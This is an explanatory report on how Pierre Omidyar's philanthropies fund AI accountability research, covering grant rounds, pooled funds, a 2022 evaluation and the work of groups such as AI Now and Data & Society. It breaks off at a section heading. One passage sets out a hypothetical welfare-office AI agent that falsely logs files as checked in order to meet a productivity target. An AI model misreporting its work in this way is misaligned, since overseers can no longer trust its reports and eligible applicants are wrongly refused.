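# AI ethics and accountability research groups funded by Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy

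## Omidyar's funding organizations and two ways of framing AI risk

Pierre Omidyar founded the online auction company eBay in 1995, and he and his wife Pam have since given large sums to philanthropy. Since 2017, some of that money has funded research on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Recipients include the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York groups that study how companies and governments use AI and how this affects the people it is used on.

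Omidyar's AI funding comes through Omidyar Network, Luminate and the AI Collaborative. All three belong to the Omidyar Group, which brings together Pierre and Pam Omidyar's philanthropic, personal and professional interests. The Omidyar Group's *What We Do* lists sixteen organizations, including a Honolulu newsroom and an entertainment studio, and describes them as operating independently. A research group described as funded by Omidyar may therefore have been chosen by the staff of any of the three funders.

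### The three organizations

Omidyar Network, which the couple started in 2004, is the oldest of the three and works mainly in the United States. Its mission, according to its *Who We Are*, is to steer digital technology so that more people share in the power, wealth and opportunities it creates. It has committed more than $1.94 billion since 2004 across all its causes, most of which are unrelated to AI. It gives grants to nonprofits and makes impact investments, buying stakes in companies for a social purpose as well as for profit. One of those stakes is in the AI developer Anthropic.

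Omidyar Network's focus on digital technology is fairly recent. Its initiatives once included education, financial inclusion and property rights, according to *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), its press release about an AI ethics fund. In June 2025, chief executive Mike Kubzansky told The 19th, a nonprofit newsroom, that the organization had "one single North Star", the deliberate governance of digital technology by society. Omidyar Network now tells applicants that it does not fund technology for education, health care or financial inclusion, or work on "coping with the downstream effects of digital technology". This suggests it would rather fund a group that wants to change how agencies buy automated systems than one that helps people appeal automated decisions.

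In April 2026, Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, succeeded Kubzansky, who left to build a new organization for AI investment. Jawando had joined in 2021 and become president in 2025. Omidyar Network (2026) called her a central architect of the existing strategy, so she will probably continue it. She said she wanted a wider range of people to shape the rules for AI, and she planned to consult underrepresented communities and influence state legislatures, according to *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Action News Jax. The same story reports that the organization funds AI researchers who want to advance health care, so its list of exclusions has exceptions. The Associated Press disclosed that it receives Omidyar Network money for its AI coverage.

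Luminate grew out of Omidyar Network's governance and citizen engagement team, which became a separate foundation in 2018. It works in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. Its original purpose, according to Luminate's *Who we are*, was democratic participation, with everyone having the information, rights and power to influence decisions that affect them. Its current mission is to make technology serve people's needs and wellbeing, with social justice and human rights as the goal. This work covers privacy, public-interest media, competition in digital markets, the environmental cost of data centers, and the working conditions of the content moderators and data labelers on whom platforms and AI systems depend. Luminate has provided $370 million to more than 500 partners since 2018, according to its *A better digital age is possible*. Melanie Hui, who had led its work in Asia, succeeded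 the founding chief executive, Stephen King, at the start of 2025, according to Civic Tech Guide.

The third body, the AI Collaborative, is separate from Omidyar Network, although Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, described it as part of the network. The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants*, an earlier list, gives the AI Collaborative its own entry. The group's current list has separate entries for Omidyar Network and "The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest". The longer name appears to be the AI Collaborative's new one, since the old name is no longer on the list and the field of work is the same. In *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the European AI & Society Fund quoted the Collaborative's policy director, Fanny Hidvégi, and described her employer as "an Initiative of The Omidyar Group".

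Martin Tisné, a former vice president of Luminate, has led the Collaborative since November 2023, according to his biography on geopolitique.eu. The group first described its purpose as helping to regulate AI on democratic principles and giving the public a voice in regulation. Its current mission includes building AI as well as governing it. Tisné also founded and chairs Current AI, a foundation that pays for public datasets and open AI tools. The French government, several philanthropies and some technology companies back the foundation. Most of its budget comes from funders other than Omidyar, so it would be wrong to count that budget as his.

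### How the money travels

A US private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. The law requires it to spend at least a set percentage of its assets every year and to make its tax filings public, as AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) explained in a story about Anthropic's decision to set up its own fund as a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC has neither duty. Omidyar Network includes both a foundation and an LLC. The foundation makes grants to charities, while the LLC can buy shares in startups and fund social welfare organizations, nonprofits that US law allows to lobby far more freely than charities. The foundation's tax returns leave out money spent through the LLC, which could include some of the most political spending.

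Grants provide either project support, which the recipient can spend only on a particular study or program, or general support, which is not tied to a project. Groups tend to prefer general support because they can use it for rent, salaries, or a report they had not planned when the grant began. General support also makes influence harder to trace, because the record shows who received the money and how much, but not which research it paid for.

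Omidyar Network says that grantees have complete control over their programs, priorities and public statements. Even if that is always true, a funder can influence a field by choosing which groups to fund. For example, it can fund a group that already thinks concentrated corporate power is the main problem with AI, without telling the group what to say. Omidyar Network doesn't accept unsolicited proposals. Its staff find candidates through their own research, other funders and existing partners, although they say they also look outside those networks.

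Pooled funds make grants even harder to trace to a donor, because several donors pay into one body, which then makes grants under its own name. In the 2017 AI ethics fund, Omidyar Network contributed $10 million of the first $27 million, The Miami Foundation held the money, and a board that included the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center chose the grants. Counted proportionally, Omidyar's money made up 37 percent of each grant from that pool. But that percentage doesn't show whether the other donors would have funded the same grant without him, and no single donor can take credit for it.

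A newer example, Humanity AI, combines two funding methods in one total. In Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025), ten foundations, with Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation as co-chairs, promised $500 million over five years. Part of the money is for "aligned" grants, which each foundation chooses and pays for itself. Another part goes into a pool that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that administers money for donors, manages and spends. The announcement did not give the amount for each. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit coalition, reported a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI. That grant came from the pool, so it can be credited only to the contributors as a group.

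### What Omidyar himself has said

When the 2017 fund began, Omidyar said he was impressed by how fast AI was developing and was "eager to ensure that ethical considerations and the human impacts" were not overlooked. He said Omidyar Network was joining so that "ethics, accountability, and governance, are considered from the earliest stages of design". Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists him among the fund's principals.

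Omidyar's mild statement stresses accountability and human impacts. That emphasis fits research on discrimination or surveillance better than research on runaway machines, but he named no particular harm and dismissed none. He made the statement almost six years before ChatGPT. Giving to this fund did not commit a donor to one view of AI. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn founder who matched Omidyar's $10 million, had also helped create OpenAI in December 2015, as Johnson (2017) noted in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*.

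Later statements on AI from the Omidyar organizations mostly carry the names of Jawando, Kubzansky and Tisné. They are good evidence of what those organizations want, but weak evidence of Omidyar's own views.

### One welfare office, two framings

Much of the argument over AI philanthropy is about framing, meaning which problem people say AI poses and therefore who should act and how. One framing focuses on near-term harms, which AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes and worse working conditions. The other focuses on catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People also call the last two existential risks.

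A county welfare office might install an AI agent, a program that carries out a chain of steps by itself, to handle applications for benefits. The agent reads each application, compares it with wage records, writes to the applicant for missing documents, and then approves or refuses. If 20,000 eligible households apply in a year and the agent wrongly refuses 3 percent of them, 600 households go without money the law entitles them to. The errors may also fall unevenly. If 2,000 of the applicants have irregular pay from several employers and the agent wrongly refuses 15 percent of those, a tenth of the applicants suffer half of the errors.

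Someone who works on near-term harms will want to know whether the office first tested the agent on old cases, whether the refusal letter gives a reason that an applicant can contest, and whether a caseworker with the authority to overrule the agent has time to review the case. They will also want to know whether the county, the vendor, or the company that built the underlying model pays if a family loses its home. These concerns don't depend on the agent being especially clever or disobedient. If the county bought it to cut spending, it may be doing exactly what it was bought for. That is why researchers in this tradition so often write about power. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to connect the harms of AI with the unchecked power of large technology companies, and treats the cuts to US agencies by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, as an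 opportunity to do so.

Suppose an engineer goes through the logs and finds that the agent marked several hundred files as "documents checked" without opening them, because the office scored it on files closed per day. For the applicants, this is another cause of wrong refusals. For someone who works on catastrophic risk, it is the most worrying fact in the case. Appeals can reverse a refusal, but here a system misreported its own work to its supervisors under pressure to meet a target, and its successors will be more capable. More agencies will use them, with wider permissions, and some of these systems may check other agents or write code for the next version. If later systems still misreport and get better at recognizing tests, staff could lose the ability to notice errors, and eventually to correct the systems or switch them off.

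That argument has weak steps. A false log entry is far from a loss of human control, and developers may find the fault and train it away. Defenders usually reply that nobody can wait for a track record of irreversible disasters, so small warning signs have to count for more than they would elsewhere. Critics answer that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of attention to events that have not happened, while the 600 households are already short of money. I think the disagreement depends largely on the empirical question of whether failures like the false log entry shrink or grow as systems become more capable, and on whether the remedies for today's agent would still work on its successors.

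Some remedies serve both camps. An algorithmic audit, a systematic test of an AI system or its training data for errors, bias or other harm, needs access to the agent and its logs whichever worry prompts it. The same auditor could measure refusal rates by type of applicant and look for false log entries. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes the foundation's support for evaluation and auditing in terms of human rights, security and safety together. Incident reporting can also serve both camps, but a rule that covers only mass-casualty events would miss the 600 households, and one that relies on complaints would miss a false log entry that hurt nobody. Liability gives developers a reason to take care in either case, but it works better for wrongful refusals, where a claimant can sue for a sum the company can pay.

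Both camps also object to leaving the rules to companies. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because the model was good at breaking into computer systems, and ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* pointed out that no regulator had required it to. Jawando has complained of the lack of a "public governance framework". In a 2023 statement in Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, she said she wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

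The two framings compete for money and legislators' time. A foundation that pays for two years of interviews with benefit claimants cannot spend the same money on experiments with deceptive models. A law on the developers of the largest models may never apply to a county office that automates benefit decisions, and a law on those decisions would not cover a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released. Omidyar Network has openly joined this competition. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* (2023) reported that its money was meant to broaden who takes part in the AI debate, and a spokesperson cited concentrated markets and a Congress stuck in "learning mode".

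Some critics go further and treat talk of catastrophe as part of the problem. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and consolidating power. A company could use the story that way, but that wouldn't show whether the risk is real. O'Reilly (2026), in *Human-Pilled*, complained more narrowly that AI labs study how to keep AI from going rogue, and their economists study job losses, but they neglect ways of creating new economic opportunities for people.

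The two framings can lead to opposite advice on open models. Tisné told Kahn that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models or spread it through open ones, and Current AI funds open tools partly for that reason. Power here means control of computing power, data, money and political influence. Someone who mainly fears a model that people cannot control has a reason to oppose releasing models openly, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them.

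## What the grant records show

Omidyar's organizations contributed to six rounds of funding for work on the social effects of AI, announced between 2017 and 2025. The announced totals add up to $982 million. The announcements specify Omidyar's share for only three rounds, and those shares add up to $41 million.

| Round | Announced total | Omidyar's part | Recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022 | $26 million | $10 million (Luminate) | 39 grantees, mostly universities by value |
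| Generative AI funding, December 2023 | $30 million | $30 million (Omidyar Network) | Advocacy, labor and auditing groups, plus venture capital funds |
| California commitment, May 2024 | $25 million | No figure (Omidyar Network) | None named |
| Grant to the European AI & Society Fund, probably 2024 | $1 million | $1 million (Luminate) | A pooled fund for European civil society |
| Current AI, February 2025 | $400 million | No figure (AI Collaborative) | Public datasets, open tools, auditing |
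| Humanity AI, October 2025 onward | $500 million | No figure (Omidyar Network) | First $8 million from the pool in May 2026 |

The records are missing figures for the largest funding rounds. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI haven't said how they divided their pledge. An equal split would make Omidyar Network's share $50 million, more than the three known sums together. The totals may also overlap, since a foundation can count one grant toward two pledges. Omidyar's spending is less than $982 million but more than $41 million.

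### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The 2017 fund is the best documented of the six, because The Miami Foundation commissioned an evaluation as the money ran out. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who wrote the evaluation in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, put the total at $26 million: $10 million each from Luminate and Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The 2017 announcements credited Luminate's $10 million to Omidyar Network, from which Luminate had not yet split off. MIT Media Lab's announcement of the first grants, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*, gives a total of $27 million and lists a fifth donor, Jim Pallotta, whom the evaluators leave out. He may have given the additional $1 million.

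That first round went to nine organizations. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, the fund's two "anchor" institutions, received $5.9 million for work on media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Seven other groups shared $1.7 million. AI Now was to study the effects of building AI into critical infrastructure, looking at bias, data collection and healthcare. Data & Society was to observe systems that depend on human labor and explain why the people in them often go unnoticed. Access Now, a digital rights group, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence both worked on the European Union's new data protection law. The rest of the money supported a conference on fairness in machine learning and two centers that were to bring the debate to Brazil and Asia.

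The fund paid a total of $23,325,884 to 39 grantees. Academic institutions received 80 percent of it, mostly through the two anchors, which received $14.5 million, or 62 percent of the total. The academic share also appears to include $662,000 for AI Now, which was then part of New York University. Advocacy groups and think tanks got about 5 percent each, media outlets 4 percent and technology companies 2 percent. The larger grants outside the anchors included $750,000 to start The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, and $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for a campaign against face surveillance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which is better known for its work on advanced AI than on present harms, received $250,000 for surveys of experts and the public, more than the $200,000 that went to Data & Society.

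Who got money depended a good deal on connections. The fund's director and the two anchors found 29 of the grants, worth $8.1 million, through their own networks. Etulain and colleagues describe this as a "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick decisions without much formal process. The fund held only one open competition that groups outside those networks could enter, a 2019 challenge on AI and the news. It paid out $750,000, about 3 percent of the total.

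### How much of a pooled grant is Omidyar's?

Luminate supplied $10 million of the $26 million that the evaluators counted, so its proportional share of each grant is 38.5 percent, slightly more than the 37 percent based on the 2017 total.

The evaluators counted five grantees as research organizations and think tanks:

- Leverhulme Centre, $252,291
- Mozilla Foundation, $250,000
- New America, $250,000
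- Data & Society, $200,000
- Digital Asia Hub, $100,000

The five groups together received $1,052,291, of which Luminate's proportional part was about $405,000. The evaluators rounded the groups' share of the fund from 4.5 percent to 5 percent, and using the rounded figure would put Luminate's part at about $450,000. By the same method, Luminate's part of Data & Society's grant was about $77,000 and its part of AI Now's about $255,000, spread over several years.

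These are bookkeeping figures, and the real effect of Luminate's money could have been much smaller or larger. Data & Society was in the first round of grants, so it might have received its $200,000 anyway if the fund had gone ahead with the other donors' $16 million. In that case, Luminate made no difference to the grant. But if the fund would have collapsed without Luminate, one of its two biggest donors, the full $200,000 depended on Luminate's money. The evaluation doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

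### The 2022 evaluation

The evaluators read more than 200 documents, mostly proposals and reports that grantees had written for the fund. They asked 37 people for interviews and completed 30: 25 with grantees, three with the anchors and two with outside organizations. Eight of the 37 grantees they surveyed answered. The fund had never written down how its grants were supposed to lead to change, so the evaluators reconstructed its goals afterward and judged the results against those.

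Ten of the 39 grantees linked a specific change in public policy or company practice to their work. Fourteen gave examples of informing officials or companies, for instance by testifying or giving briefings. Seven, whose grants totaled $1.37 million, reported only the papers or prototypes they had produced.

The one-in-four figure depends heavily on self-reports from grantees, who had an obvious reason to tell a funder that its money had worked. The cases behind it vary a lot in strength. The best is probably the Oxford Internet Institute's research on measuring discrimination, because Amazon published an account of how the research had shaped its bias-testing software. The ACLU of Massachusetts also has a fairly good case. It used the grant to hire a policy lawyer, who worked on a campaign that won bans on face surveillance in at least seven cities and towns. Some of those places might have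 acted anyway, but there are few steps between the grant and the bans, and they are easy to check.

AI Now reported that the Canadian government had proposed requiring algorithmic impact assessments, reviews of the likely effects of an automated system, for all systems under a new federal standard. The evaluators confirmed that the government now promotes such assessments, but this doesn't show how much AI Now influenced the policy. Mozilla's claim that its fellows contributed to Twitter's and Pinterest's bans on political advertising is weaker, since Mozilla conceded that direct attribution was difficult.

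Self-reporting can also miss real effects. Several grantees told the evaluators that technology companies rarely admit to taking advice, and that confidentiality agreements or fear of spoiling a relationship kept the grantees from describing some of their influence. So the one-in-four figure could be too low as well as too high. There is no way to tell what the funding added without comparing the grantees with similar organizations that did not get it.

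Citation counts depend less on what grantees chose to report. The evaluators randomly sampled 45 academic works from the fund's output and found that a third had at least 100 citations, while 31 percent had five or fewer. The conference on fairness in machine learning also seems to have been a good use of $166,714. With the fund's support, it grew from a small annual workshop into a stand-alone conference under the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists.

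### The $30 million for generative AI

The kind of recipient changed after ChatGPT was released. Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), with three aims.

1. **Inclusion.** More kinds of people should take part in the debate over AI and in making its products. Humane Intelligence, which organizes public exercises to find faults in AI models, was to expand its auditing work. The Collective Intelligence Project was to run assemblies on how to govern AI.
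2. **Competition.** No handful of companies should control the technology. AI Now was to do policy research on oversight and the concentration of power. Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, was to develop proposals for public alternatives to commercial AI.
3. **Workers.** Employees should share in the gains from AI and have a say in how employers use it. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was to bring workers' accounts to Congress and state legislatures.

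None of these partners is a university. The purpose of AI Now's funding also changed, from bias and healthcare in 2017 to corporate power in 2023, although Omidyar Network may have chosen AI Now for work the group was already doing.

The $30 million is hard to use as a measure of research funding. Omidyar Network named only some of its partners and gave no amount for any of them. It also planned to put part of the money into private venture capital funds that back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, electric car batteries and small-business analytics. The announcement doesn't give the size of those investments, so the nonprofits' share can't be calculated from it.

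### California and Europe

Even less is on record about the next round. In May 2024 the Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation jointly committed $25 million to organizations that work on equity in AI, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024). They announced it at a state summit on generative AI, in response to Governor Gavin Newsom's order that California study the technology's uses and risks. The statement lists neither the recipients nor each foundation's share. Omidyar Network's share may have been part of its $30 million from the year before.

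In Europe, Luminate gave $1 million to the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund that supports civil society groups. The fund, not Luminate, chooses the recipients. The fund's undated announcement, *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, appears to date from 2024, since it refers to a new political cycle in the EU and a target for 2025. The grant was meant to help more organizations build skills for long-term work on AI policy and to strengthen the voice of people at risk from harms such as algorithmic discrimination and economic exclusion. The fund had just opened a €4 million program to help advocates test the EU's new technology laws and demand redress under them. Luminate is also among the backers of the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin.

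Current AI is far bigger, and Omidyar's part in it is much less clear. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (Current AI, 2025), released at a summit in Paris, described a $400 million investment but not how much each partner contributed. It listed seven core partners: the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, Ford and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The money is for datasets, open tools, and methods of auditing AI and involving the public. Only the auditing and public involvement work resembles what AI Now or Data & Society do. A count of Omidyar's support for accountability research should therefore leave out most of Current AI, even if the AI Collaborative's contribution becomes known.

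### Humanity AI

The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) lists Omidyar Network's nine partners in Humanity AI as Mellon, Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. Each of the ten agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The security area covers driverless cars and automated lending decisions as well as physical and digital safety.

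Press accounts of the first grants from the shared pool, in May 2026, gave different counts, and the funders' own announcements may be to blame. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names seven organizations that received $500,000 each and $3 million for a program called AI Civics. That makes $6.5 million, although the same announcement gives the total as $8 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the full list, with three more grants of $500,000:

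- AI Now Institute
- Center for Democracy and Technology
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
- Council on Foreign Relations
- Distributed AI Research Institute
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

Ten grants of $500,000 plus $3 million for AI Civics total $8 million. Ford counted twelve grantee organizations, which is consistent with these grants if the other two are the leader of AI Civics, Data & Society, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. The other $10 million in the headline was for an open call that had not yet begun.

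AI Now's grant was for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government. AI Civics is instead about how communities can have a say in whether and how AI is built and used, and its first phase brings people together in libraries across the country. The $3 million is fifteen times what Data & Society received from the 2017 fund, but it pays mainly for public participation. The announcements don't include the split between the two partners.

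The open call is unlikely to pay for much research either, because projects that are mainly research don't qualify. Humanity AI (2026) opened it on September 10 with a deadline of October 21, and does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects in education, labor, and the arts and humanities, but leaves out democracy and security, the other two of the original five areas. Communities affected by AI must set the goals and lead the work, and projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools are excluded. A union's challenge to surveillance in its members' workplace would fit well, but a think tank's report on the same surveillance would have to be part of a campaign led by the workers.

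The foundations have not published how much each paid into the pool, so Omidyar Network may have supplied a large part of AI Now's $500,000 or very little of it.

### Direct grants and other funders

AI Now's share of the $30 million is the only money in these rounds that clearly went directly from an Omidyar organization to either of the two New York groups, and the size of that share is unknown. Omidyar Network did not name Data & Society as a partner in that round. Data & Society's documented Omidyar-linked funding came through two pooled funds, the 2017 initiative and Humanity AI.

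Either group may have received other direct grants that no press release mentioned. Omidyar Network's Form 990-PF tax return would list grants from its foundation but not from its LLC.

Other foundations have together given AI Now more than the Humanity AI pool has. The MacArthur Foundation awarded it $2 million to expand its work on national security and AI. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* records $367,500 for the year from November 2025. With the pool's $500,000, the total is $2.87 million. Even if Omidyar Network had funded the whole pool, it would have supplied 17 percent of that total. MacArthur and Ford also pay into the pool, so AI Now depends on a few foundations, and Omidyar Network appears to be one of the smaller donors among them.

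MacArthur gave Data & Society $500,000 for work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI, a sixth of what the Humanity AI pool committed to AI Civics. Both of MacArthur's grants are "aligned" grants under Humanity AI, so none of that money is Omidyar's.

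## What the funded groups study and have found

Only some of the funded groups do research. AI Now, Data & Society, the AI Accountability Lab and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) publish studies, and AI Now also campaigns. Humane Intelligence and the Collective Intelligence Project run exercises in which members of the public test AI models or say how the models should behave. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute advocates for workers. The studies show what kind of group the funders chose, but not exactly what the grants paid for.

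### AI Now's move from bias to corporate power

AI Now's early work was largely about bias, but its leaders now think the main problem is who controls the technology. Sarah Myers West, who now co-directs AI Now, said in *Make It Count*, a Ford Foundation series on inequality, that building AI takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and that the few companies with both gain economic and political power from them. She pointed to AI Now's 2023 report on computing power, which identified six regulatory agencies around the world that had opened or recently finished investigations into the markets for AI infrastructure. Regulators evidently shared the concern, though an investigation doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

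In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that since about 2012, developers have improved models largely by using more data and computing power, which favors the companies that already own both. Newer developers have to rent from these companies or take their money. OpenAI had backing from Microsoft, and Anthropic had backing from Amazon and Google. Even OpenAI, the best-known startup, needed a larger company's route to customers, which is why it offered to buy the Chrome browser when the US government asked a court to make Google sell it. AI Now is therefore much more concerned with whether OpenAI's power is good for society than with whether ChatGPT is useful.

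AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) collects more than ten years of cases from areas such as healthcare, education and immigration enforcement, including MyCity, a New York project that cost millions of dollars and, in AI Now's view, brought the public no tangible benefit. The report concludes from these cases that AI consistently makes ordinary people's lives worse. These cases can show that a harm is real and keeps happening, but they can't show how often AI helps, because the report didn't sample projects that went well.

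In the report, AI Now also called the AI market a bubble and said no profitable use was in sight. It contrasted OpenAI's $5 billion loss with its $300 billion valuation. Those figures date from early 2025, and by September 2026 AI Now's chief AI scientist was calling OpenAI a trillion-dollar company. A higher valuation doesn't rule out a bubble, but investors clearly did not adopt AI Now's view. The bubble claim also seems to conflict with the claim about power, since companies that are about to fail should not need restraining. AI Now answers that the largest firms gain from the data center boom even if AI disappoints.

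### Data centers and nursing apps

Much of AI Now's newest work is about data centers, and this research is hard to separate from its campaigning. *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) collects measures that towns, states and Congress could use to stop or slow construction, such as moratoriums, zoning rules, limits on noise and water use, and protection for other electricity customers. Brennan and Finn consulted dozens of community groups and experts. The toolkit rates existing and proposed policies as very strong, strong or weak, and its stated purpose is to help people find the strongest possible action against a data center. It assumes that data centers take more from a community than they give, a view AI Now defends in a separate guide.

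Omaar and Pasricha (2026) replied in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that people often misidentify the causes of these problems. Both sides could be right in different places, because a new data center can raise household bills if the utility spreads the cost of new power lines over all its customers, but may not if the data center's owner has to pay for them.

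A later project is easier for outsiders to use. AI Now Institute (2026) released a working draft in June on who finances, builds and powers American data centers, along with a database of developers and private equity firms that it compiled with two other advocacy groups. AI Now concludes that the data center boom strengthens companies that were already powerful. The project is again meant to help local opponents, but anyone can check an entry about who owns a site and use a form to report omissions from the database.

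AI Now is open about this double role. In *The Data Center Storm*, a presentation for campaigners, Finn (2026) listed the organization's three kinds of work: research, using openings for policy change, and supporting local action. In October 2026, AI Now co-hosted the People's AI Assembly, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, discussed limits on data centers, according to AI Now Institute's *Press*. Finn also said that AI Now takes no money from corporate donors. That rule still allows funding from foundations that own shares in AI companies, as Omidyar Network does in Anthropic.

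The work on labor is closer to ordinary social science. Katie Wells of AI Now studies apps that hire nurses shift by shift as independent contractors. For *Uber for Nursing*, an earlier report published by the Roosevelt Institute in 2024, she and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who found work through such apps. The report describes workers bidding against each other for shifts, which pushes pay down. Interviews are a good way to learn how these apps treat people, but 29 can't show how common the experience is. AI Now also co-wrote a February 2025 report on "surveillance" prices and wages, which companies set for each person using data about them.

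### AI Now's work on safety

AI Now also works on safety in the older engineering sense, which concerns systems whose failure can kill people. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, is a former OpenAI safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants. The institute lists two 2024 papers on military AI, an April 2025 paper on weakened safety frameworks, and *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), on the loosening of nuclear regulation to suit the AI industry.

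In the April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West argued that AI developers had replaced the risk thresholds of nuclear and defense engineering with vaguer ones, and that this makes it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems. The paper compares standards and reports no tests of models. AI Now's concerns include large-scale harms, such as reactor accidents and mistaken airstrikes, as well as discrimination. *Artificial Power* also warns that if banks, hospitals and schools all rely on one cloud provider, a single outage could stop them all. However, AI Now rejects the idea that disaster will come from a machine with aims of its own.

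### Data & Society

Data & Society is better known for fieldwork on how people use systems outside the laboratory. For *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospital that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis. They found that it worked because nurses interpreted the alerts and persuaded doctors to act on them, labor that few people outside the ward noticed. The study covers one hospital, but it explains how a model could do well in tests and then fail at a hospital with fewer nurses.

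*Assembling Accountability* (2021), the group's study of algorithmic impact assessment by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares assessments in other fields, such as environmental planning. It identifies ten things that any system of assessment has to settle, including who carries out the assessment, who can read it and what redress follows. Moss and colleagues warn that the impacts assessors choose to measure may differ from the harm people suffer. For example, an assessor who reported only the welfare agent's average error would miss the much higher error rate among applicants with irregular pay.

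Data & Society has since begun studying data centers, as AI Now did before it. Its *Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity* (Tamara Kneese and Maia Woluchem, July 2025) used published figures on energy and water to dispute the industry's economic promises. *The Big AI State* (2026) returned to the money behind the boom. The group's researchers have also been working in Pennsylvania towns. *The Hidden Costs of AI* announced a complete report for late 2026 and described a new focus on who has the authority to decide about AI infrastructure and how residents can influence those decisions. AI Civics, the library program that Humanity AI funds, takes up the same questions about AI in general, and its success will depend on whether anyone in power acts on what the participants say.

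### The smaller groups

The most prominent academic study connected with any of these groups is *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Its last-named author is Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and their colleagues examined research papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that cited them. Most of the papers and patents enabled the targeting of human bodies or body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that could be used for surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Some of that increase probably reflects the growth of the field, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone built or sold the product. The study's link to Luminate's funding is weak because the team posted a first version in 2023, before the lab opened.

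Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, founded DAIR. According to the Ford Foundation, Humanity AI's grant is meant to connect researchers who work within affected communities. For example, in the *Data Workers' Inquiry*, which DAIR ran with German partners, people who label data and moderate content investigated their own workplaces. Such researchers can learn things that a visiting academic would miss, but they are few and choose to take part, so their accounts are better for discovering problems than for measuring them.

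At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, Humane Intelligence helped run a public red-teaming exercise where about 2,200 people tried to make eight language models fail. The group's co-founder Rumman Chowdhury told Omidyar Network that its seed money had already helped fund the design of such exercises. These exercises are good at finding kinds of failure that a company's own testers overlooked, but they can't show how often ordinary users would encounter those failures, because the participants are trying to cause them.

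Of the funded groups, the Collective Intelligence Project works closest to AI alignment, the technical field that tries to make models act as people intend. In 2023, before Omidyar Network announced funding for the group, the project worked with Anthropic to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic then trained a small model on their answers and found it less biased than a model that used the company's own principles, and about equally capable. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that a much more capable model would keep to the principles.

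The AFL-CIO Technology Institute does the least research. Its director, Amanda Ballantyne, described its work as giving workers hands-on training, bringing their knowledge into the design of AI tools, and bringing their testimony to legislators. Testimony can alert a legislator to a problem, but a union will naturally choose witnesses who support its case.

### Does talk of AGI serve the companies?

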